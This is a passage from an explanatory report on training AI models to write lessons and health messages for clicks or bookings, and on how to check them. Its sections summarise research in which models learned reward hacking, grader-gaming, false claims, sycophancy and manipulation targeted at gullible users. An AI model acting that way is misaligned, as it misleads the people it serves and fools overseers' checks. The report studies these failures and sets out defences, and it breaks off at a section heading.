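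The study applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between what users and company leaders wanted.

Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but the model then needed that tool to finish its task.

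| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only those results would have thought training had improved the model.

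Højmark and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages this because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy for almost any task. Their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming exercises, and the released o3 also had safety training. Nobody has run the same test on a model trained on clicks or practice scores. A small model trained only to write flu messages may never represent its grader. But a school or county would probably start from a capable commercial model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning. Such a model might work out that its reward depends on predicted clicks and write to raise that prediction, even when it is instructed to give clear information.

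### The case for imperfect metrics

Unmeasured content also fails, and its failures are harder to notice. For example, most of the social media posts about HIV that University of Pennsylvania researchers collected gave readers nothing to act on. A health department that rejects an imperfect metric will usually rely on guesswork instead, so the metric only has to work better than guessing. People are poor at guessing which message will work, as the Walmart reminders and the headline experiments showed.

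A moderate amount of optimisation often improves the content. In the worked example, choosing the best of ten drafts raised the expected goal from 0 to 0.8, even though some drafts used tricks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about far more powerful systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective will produce a catastrophe. It also proves that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results.

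The right amount is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because errors that will stay harmless look the same as errors that will become harmful. Aouad and colleagues' rule helps with the part of the problem caused by too few comparisons, but not the part caused by a metric that differs from the goal.

However, a team doesn't need to know the breaking point in advance if it can tell when the model has reached it and return to an earlier version, as Meta did with its ad model. This works only if the team keeps measuring something close to the goal and one bad batch of messages does no lasting damage. It also helps if the model changes only slightly between checks.

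A county could meet these conditions by having the model write ten drafts, letting staff reject any that use tricks, and comparing vaccination rates for a random share of residents. Training a model on clicks all winter and then checking vaccination records in the spring would not meet them.

Schools are in a harder position because the exam comes once a year, while a model can go through thousands of adjustments in a day. By the time exam results show that practice scores no longer reflect what students learn, a whole class will have spent the year on the worksheets.

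## When the model learns to deceive or manipulate its audience

Exam results will eventually reveal that worksheets teach too little algebra, but they may never reveal that a tutor keeps students working by misleading them about how well they are doing, because those students might still pass. Similarly, vaccination numbers would not reveal that the county's deadline was invented, since it raised vaccinations as well as clicks and bookings. Misleading people is one way to raise a response metric, and a model can learn to do it even if nobody wants it to.

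### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have variously defined manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, as pressure that falls short of coercion, and as trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the decision. This definition includes lying and playing on someone's guilt without their noticing, but excludes giving reasons and coercion because people can usually see both.

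This definition requires an intention, which is awkward when a trained model writes the message and the county only wanted more bookings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, address that situation. They don't settle on one definition, but describe four things to look for:

- *Incentive*: influencing people in this way would have raised the system's reward during training.
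- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning around its effect on people, and doesn't just hit on the behaviour by chance.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they see problems with requiring any of the other three. They also warn against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, a program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning would be manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence students.

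More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defined AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. The paper tests a way of alerting users to manipulative chatbots.

Three invented texts show where these definitions differ. The first is a flu message with a photograph of a patient on a ventilator and an accurate count of last winter's deaths. The second is the message about a reserved dose that expires on Friday. In the third, a tutor trained on return visits tells a student who got three problems out of ten right, "You have a real gift for algebra."

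| Text | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal | Probably not, because residents can see that the county is trying to frighten them | Incentive, but little covertness | No, because the county's aim is obvious |
| False deadline | Yes, if somebody intended it | Incentive and covertness, but doubtful harm | Unclear, because the trick is hidden but the aim isn't |
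| Flattery | Yes, if somebody intended it | Incentive, covertness and, if the student stops practising, harm | Yes, because the student doesn't know that the training rewarded return visits |

The fear appeal looks worse if manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic smoking warnings, which tell smokers nothing new but don't clearly seem manipulative. The false deadline is the most clearly wrong of the three, but a definition that requires harm could miss it, and the EU's legal ban probably would too.

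Another view in philosophy holds that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. It treats manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether people get good reasons for what they do. By that standard, a model trained only on clicks is suspect whatever it writes, because a click earns the same reward whether the text gave the reader a good reason or a bad one.

For a school or health department, the most useful test is whether a message would still work if its audience knew all the facts behind it. This is close to the openness principle in *Nudge*, which the false deadline failed because it works only while people believe it. The ventilator photograph passes the test, but the compliment doesn't, because it would stop working if the student knew that the tutor gives it to everyone who seems about to give up. The test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it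 can be applied to a model whose developers may not have intended to manipulate anyone.

### How training produces it by accident

Training on bookings rewards a false statement about a reserved dose as readily as a true one about Saturday opening hours. The model can already write a false deadline because its pre-training text includes novels, advertisements and scams, so reinforcement learning only has to make such sentences more common. Carroll and colleagues add that opportunities for manipulation grow when training rewards results over a longer period. A long series of recommendations might get someone addicted to a video site, which a single recommendation can't do.

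### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on its users' ratings learns to deceive or manipulate them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users, giving a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings.

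| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | Support for what they wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with software that fails | Not hearing about the error | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | Leave out the risks |
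| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the first setting so that most users rewarded sound advice. The minority who still rewarded encouragement had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

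To see why 2% is enough, suppose these users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and everyone else does the opposite.

Sound advice for everyone = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

Encouragement for everyone = 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96

Encouragement for the 2% only = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

Targeting a group earns slightly more reward than honesty, however small the group, provided the model can recognise its members. If it can't, giving everyone sound advice earns the most. The personal details that let a tutor adapt to a student therefore also make targeting possible. Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

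One of the two safeguards the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did make the chatbot look safer on standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Those tests measured toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, they showed no difference from the original model, even without the added examples.

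In the other safeguard, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the traveller would discover at the airport.

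Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the one about harmful decisions unrealistic. No real people rated the conversations. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a weakness in the ratings, but not how many real users would rate conversations that way. These limits are less reassuring given the 2% finding, because one person in fifty plausibly does reward bad advice sometimes.

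### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for Amazon products, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters, voted for one. The characters weren't set up to reward bad behaviour. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning versions. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

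Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. These are the results for the second method, with the relative changes in brackets.

| What the judge looked for | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
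| Figures in speeches that weren't in the source | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Figures in posts that weren't in the source | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

El and Zou highlight the 189% increase in what they call disinformation. Qwen's count rose from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. The judge checked only whether a text contained numbers that weren't in the source, which is narrower than the word "disinformation" suggests. One post changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. This test would also count a correct figure from elsewhere, but it would miss an invented quotation without a number. When people rechecked 20 texts for each measure, they agreed with the judge on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed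 on 16.

Winning and misleading are less closely connected than the paper's title implies. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.08% of contests against the original model's, so the training had hardly improved them, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. In that case, the increase in dishonesty can't have been a side effect of greater success.

The make-up of the audience also mattered. The original audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation and populist language rose again, but unsupported figures in speeches didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A county that trained its model on simulated residents could therefore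 get more or less deception depending on how it described them.

El and Zou then showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product, though no one had to buy it. The participants picked the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulated audience had predicted. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them.

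This is good evidence that pleasing a simulated audience can also please a real one, but it doesn't show that real readers preferred to be misled. The judge flagged only about three more pitches in 1,024 after training than before, far too few to explain a six-point advantage. El and Zou suggest that real readers might even discourage fabrication, since they know things that a simulated reader doesn't.

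### The GPT-4o update

Something similar had already happened with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

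On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial on their own. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. It is consistent with what happened at Meta, where giving more weight to users' heart reactions made the assistant less helpful.

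OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the favourable trial less surprising. Its 34 participants saw pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed when a chatbot pretended to be an authority or pried into their private lives. They often missed flattery or accepted it as normal politeness, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some noticed the manipulation and still preferred it because it was comforting. Such people would rate a sycophantic model well.

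### How easily AI changes people's minds

Language models can flatter people's existing opinions, but they can also change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. On British political issues, the AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

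The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was wrong. If readers can't tell true claims from false ones, a reward based on their response can't penalise the false ones.

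Some of the same researchers had earlier tested how training for persuasion affects accuracy, in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. In one method, a reward model learned from past conversations which replies changed people's minds, then picked the most promising of several candidates at each turn. Training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. These experiments are closer to the county's plan than the simulations are, because the reward came from real people's responses. But the models had instructions to win an argument, and a model that packs in more claims may get more of them wrong without any strategy to deceive people.

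In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

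Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect could have been zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. When it did appear, it took up a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation also had the advantage that people answered the questions straight afterwards. But even among people whose chats had offered a chance to raise the argument within a day of the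 final survey, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one.

Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Those ratings might discourage a company from using covert persuasion, but a model trained on them could also learn to be subtler. Velez and colleagues had a reward model, trained to predict which replies people like, score covert and open arguments written in answer to the same messages. It scored the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher.

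The experiment changed only the assistant's instructions, so it doesn't show what a model trained to persuade could do, but it does show that results from arranged conversations can greatly overstate what happens in ordinary use. Most of the effect of an arranged conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

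### Lessons and health messages

A school or health department's good intentions aren't part of the reward, and they may even make deception harder to spot. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, an official who read a similar justification for a false deadline might find it convincing, because the vaccine is good for most residents.

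The covert chatbot was limited because it had to wait for people to mention the economy. A tutor or a vaccination campaign wouldn't have that limit, since a teacher can require a class to use a tutor and a flu message is about flu vaccination from the start. In a side experiment that resembled a lesson more than ordinary chatbot use, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

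A text message is too short for 37 claims, so the county's messages will probably have smaller effects than the conversations did. But a resident only has to believe a false deadline long enough to book an appointment, so the fading that weakens political persuasion gives residents little protection.

The metric affects which kind of manipulation is likely. Bookings reward urgency, real or false, return visits reward flattery, and likes and shares reward agreement. Rewarding agreement could lead a vaccine campaign to discourage vaccination if its audience is hesitant. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reactions from a simulated social network in which people engage only with posts close to their own opinion, and the model learned to match the prevailing view.

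Suppose opinions about the flu vaccine run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and people engage only with posts within 0.2 of their own view. In one town, 60% of residents are at 0.3 and 40% are at 0.8. A sceptical post at 0.3 can engage 60% of residents, a supportive post at 0.8 can engage 40%, and a balanced post at 0.55 engages nobody. If the town's health department trained a model on engagement, the model would end up writing sceptical posts.

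The simulation produces this result because its designers assumed that people ignore views unlike their own. Real residents are less predictable, but real engagement has biases too. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) found that videos got more likes per view when they used emotional and moral appeals, and fewer when they used logical arguments and cited experts. The videos also differed in other ways, so the style may not have caused the difference. But a model trained on those likes would still learn to use fewer of the arguments that help people judge a claim.

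Students are probably more exposed to manipulation than residents. Everyone receives the same bulk text, so it can't single out the gullible, although a system that chose wording based on each resident's records could. A tutor sees a student's mistakes, hesitations and complaints, and can easily tell from them who needs reassurance. It could learn to tell those students that they are nearly there while correcting confident students honestly, and the average conversation would look fine. Struggling students would also find it hard to object, since they can't easily judge whether the praise is deserved. Shi and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability.

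There is less evidence from health. The trials of HPV vaccine chatbots compared parents with and without a chatbot, so they can't show how training on bookings would change what a chatbot tells people. The simulations suggest that such training would reward false statements that bring in bookings and that readers can't check. How often that would happen with real patients is unknown. Complaints would be a poor way to find out, because although a student who believed the flattery may discover the truth at the exam, a resident who hurries to the clinic on Friday for a "reserved" vaccine still gets it and has no reason to suspect that nobody had reserved it.

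## Checking and limiting a model trained this way

When a message fills a clinic by giving a false deadline, the attendance figures look good and nobody complains, so somebody has to look for the falsehood deliberately. It is best to start before training, when no resident has received the message and the model hasn't learned to prefer it.

### Reading the highest-scoring drafts before training

Before training, a team should find out what kind of text would earn the most reward. The county could have the untrained model write 5,000 flu messages, score them all with the reward model and read the top 50. If 1% of the messages were high-scoring tricks, as in the earlier example, the top 50 would be almost all tricks, while a random sample of 50 would probably contain none. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend publishing what an output with a perfect score looks like, which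 in their experiment was one activity repeated five times.

Staff can also try to write a high-scoring message that they would be ashamed to send. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates this search. A "Hacker" model learns to find texts that the reward model overrates, and an "Auditor" model learns to recognise them. The Auditor then cuts the reward for suspicious texts during the main training.

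*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar approach for multi-step computer tasks. The developers used AI agents to look for ways to cheat, fixed the tasks, and kept auditing during training in case the model found new shortcuts. Confirmed cheating earned a reward of zero and stayed below 2% of attempts. That figure excludes any cheating they missed, and flattery of a student would be harder to confirm than cheating on a computer task.

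### Adding a second objective

If the team finds a problem during the inspection, it can change the reward. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) trained a small Llama model to rewrite *New York Times* articles to be more engaging without becoming more politically slanted. GPT-4o-mini judged which versions were more engaging and which were more polarising, and the training gave the two judgements equal weight. They also trained a comparison model on engagement alone.

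The table gives the average change from the original article on a ten-point scale.

| Who rated the articles | Engagement, both objectives | Engagement, one objective | Slant, both objectives | Slant, one objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +2.13 | +2.57 | +0.80 | +1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.82 | +1.49 | +0.88 | +1.15 |
| 180 students | +0.62 | +0.62 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| One hired rater | +1.31 | +1.39 | +1.42 | +1.89 |

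The second objective limited the increase in slant with little or no loss of engagement, but it didn't prevent the increase. Only the students rated the rewritten articles as less slanted than the originals, and their ratings varied so much that the drop of 0.20 could easily be due to chance. The students and the hired rater scored the articles for the researchers. Nobody tested whether real readers clicked on the articles, finished them or came back.

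Giving slant more weight lowered both slant and engagement, but engagement fell almost twice as much. Cheng and colleagues got a better result by starting from a model that had learned to write less polarising articles, then adding engagement as the second objective. Slant fell by 0.78 points and engagement stayed about the same. A county could likewise start from a model that imitates its plainest and most accurate messages.

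With a weighted sum, a gain on one objective can still offset a loss on the other. Suppose the county scores each message from 0 to 10 for predicted bookings and for accuracy, then averages the two. A message with a false deadline that scores 10 for bookings and 4 for accuracy averages 7, which beats an honest message that scores 3 and 10 and averages 6.5. The county can avoid this by rejecting every false message before comparing predicted bookings.

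### Penalising clickbait

Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, apply a penalty while the model is writing and leave its weights unchanged. Two small models score each possible next word together with the headline so far. One looks for chosen ways of attracting interest, and the other estimates how likely the headline is to be clickbait. In simplified form:

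Score of next word = ln(probability) + *a* × engagement − *b* × clickbait

Suppose the county's message begins "Flu shots are", and the model gives "vanishing" and "free" a 10% probability each. "Vanishing" scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.8 for clickbait, while "free" scores 0.5 and 0.1. With the engagement weight *a* at 0.5 and no clickbait penalty, "vanishing" ranks higher, with a total of −1.85 compared with −2.05 for "free". With the clickbait weight *b* at 1, "free" ranks higher, with a total of −2.15 compared with −2.65 for "vanishing".

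The clickbait model separated neutral from clickbait headlines almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the clickbait from a list of tactics, so real clickbait may be harder to recognise. Aperstein and colleagues didn't test the rewritten headlines on people, and their examples are mixed. The system with the penalty turned a plain report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million contract into "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This leaves out the amount and hints at a problem that the original doesn't mention.

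Like the penalties on drift and length, this one ignores truth, so a calm, specific lie about a reserved dose might pass easily.

### Asking several reward models

A reward model can be wrong about unusual texts without giving any sign of it. One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust their scores less when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that three common ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula and differ in how cautious they are.

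| | Flashy message | Plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.2 from every model |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 1.2 |
| Average minus 0.25 × variance | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The average selects the flashy message, and the two more cautious rules select the plain one. However, the cautious rules help only if the models disagree more when they are more likely to be wrong. Hahami and colleagues point out that, with five models, the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

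The evidence favours these methods when the errors are unrelated. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports less gaming on three datasets when training gave uncertain scores less influence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on the average of many reward models approaches training on the true reward if their errors cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the models share, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found real cases of gaming that reward model ensembles failed to prevent.

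Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how this can happen. They trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it when an evaluator model judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed, and the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators, one of them the model in training, made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the evaluator the correct answer to just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

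A school could use verified answers in this way to stop a model from teaching false algebra. The county has a different problem, because five reward models trained on the same booking records would all correctly predict that a false deadline increases bookings. There would be no uncertainty to penalise, so the county needs to measure something other than bookings.

### Watching a withheld measure during training

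A withheld measure is a measure of quality or harm that the team uses to check the model but not to train it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the training score and a separate reference score shows how far a model has over-optimised. For the county, the reference score could be nurses' ratings of a fresh sample of drafts.

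*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon such a gap appears. The researchers took an AI judge's score and added a bonus for a meaningless feature, such as praise for the model's own answer. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. In nearly every case, use of the trick then grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps.

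One of the two datasets consisted of health questions. Training without a bonus raised the model's score on a health test from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The model also tended to find a trick sooner if the feature it exploited already appeared more often in good answers. The county should therefore expect early trouble from features such as urgency, which a good message about a real closing date would also have.

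Checking only at the end could miss all of this, so a team should check about every 20 steps and go back to the last good version when the withheld measure falls. It also needs to keep the texts. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends logging every attempt with each part of its reward, because the total score also rises when a model games it. Someone who finds an invented deadline can then search the logs to see when it first appeared.

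Stopping early leaves the faulty reward in place, as Rentschler and Roberts note, so the next training run can fail in the same way. If a team repeatedly picks the version that nurses rate highest, it begins to optimise those ratings too, so it should reserve at least one other measure for the final check.

### Facts, blind ratings and small audits

Before release, staff should compare every factual claim with an approved source. *What's Going On With Me*, a study in which GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters for patients, found that 31 of 860 sentences were medically incorrect. About a quarter of the sentences added medical information that wasn't in the original. GPT-4 is an old model, but even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many letters. At 3.6% per sentence, about 30% of ten-sentence letters would contain an error if errors occurred independently.

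Experts should also rate the texts without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include some deliberately bad texts, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz advise, to show whether the raters can tell good texts from bad ones. Evaluators should then compare ratings and errors across groups, such as strong and struggling students, or residents who receive the message in different languages.

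Reading a sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs independently in 0.1% of texts, then:

Chance of seeing at least one in *n* texts = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Texts read | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A reader who recognises the fault only half the time must read about 6,000 texts to have a 95% chance of catching it. An audit of 3,000 texts that finds no faults is still consistent with a fault rate of up to about 0.1%, or 100 people in a mailing of 100,000 individually written messages.

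The sample also has to include the situations that trigger the fault. Suppose 2% of students tell the tutor they are about to give up, and it responds to one in 20 of them with false praise. The fault then appears in 0.1% of conversations, and an auditor who picks conversations at random needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who tests only messages from discouraged students needs about 59. One who writes 10,000 test questions from confident students will find nothing. For the same reason, standard tests missed the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which gave bad advice only to users who rewarded it.

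The audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an AI model for office work, found almost exactly this rate. It examined 4,352 attempts and confirmed four cases of gaming, all from repeated attempts at the same task. Without that task, it would have found none. Auditors should therefore list the cues that might matter, such as discouragement, fear of needles or poor English, and test each one separately. *Occamy-1.0* also warns against choosing training examples by high reward alone, because the model can then learn to repeat an accidental exploit.

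### What staff catch and what they miss

Human review makes a large difference when reviewers have time and know the subject. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a drop in the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them. It also says that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Training on clicks gives a model an incentive to omit information, such as the clinic's opening hours, so reviewers need a checklist of what every message must include.

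Review also takes time. In one simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. If a county employee needs only 30 seconds per text, 3,000 texts take 25 hours, but 100,000 take more than 800. Staff with that much to read are likely to skim, especially when most drafts are fine. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages about patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in under 1% of replies. A reviewer who read 100 such replies would have at least a one-in-three chance of seeing no disclosure, and might start to trust the drafts. The county can measure attention by slipping known bad messages into the queue and counting how many of them staff reject.

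Reviewers' decisions can also become a response metric. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. Researchers often measured the amount of editing. A developer could easily reward a model for drafts that staff accept unchanged, and Jiang and colleagues have proposed training Meta's ad model on advertisers' acceptance. Acceptance would rise partly because the drafts improved, but a tired reviewer also accepts a false sentence that looks routine, and the model would earn the same reward for it. Staff decisions should remain a check on the model, with a separate record of the errors that staff miss.

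### A trial after release

Even a message that passes these checks may not work, so the county should randomly assign residents to receive either the new message or its best existing one, then compare vaccination records. A trial with 8,300 residents per message could detect a serious drop in vaccination, but a county of ordinary size has too few residents to show whether the new message is slightly better.

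The county could check for harm that the records don't show by following up with residents months later, telling them the facts behind the message they received, and asking whether they feel misled. It would need about 1,060 replies per message to detect an increase from 5% to 8% in the share who feel misled.

The school could randomly give students in the same class different versions of the worksheets. With 1,600 students per version, it could detect a difference of 0.1 SD on an unaided test. The weakest quarter would contain 400 students per version, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 SD among them.

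The table sets out a minimum plan for each case, apart from anything the law requires.

| | Algebra worksheets | Flu messages |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld measures | Teachers' blind ratings, range of skills covered, hints that give away answers | Nurses' blind ratings, false claims, missing practical details |
| Stop training if | Ratings fall at two checks in a row, or more hints give away answers | Ratings fall at two checks in a row, or an invented fact appears |
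| Read before release | Every worksheet, plus 60 conversations per suspected cue if there is a tutor | Every message, or 3,000 plus 60 per suspected cue if the model writes to individuals |
| Trial | 1,600 students per version | 8,300 residents per message |
| Outcome and follow-up | Unaided test at the end of term and again a year later | Vaccinations after three months and a survey in spring |
| Withdraw after release if | Scores are reliably lower, overall or in the weakest quarter | Vaccinations are reliably lower, or more residents feel misled |
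| Who can halt it | Any teacher for a worksheet, the head of mathematics for the whole system | Any clinic nurse for a message, the county's medical officer for the whole system |

A confirmed falsehood should be enough to stop a message at once, without waiting for the trial. The people who can halt the whole system shouldn't be judged on practice scores or bookings.

### Writing new texts or selecting approved ones

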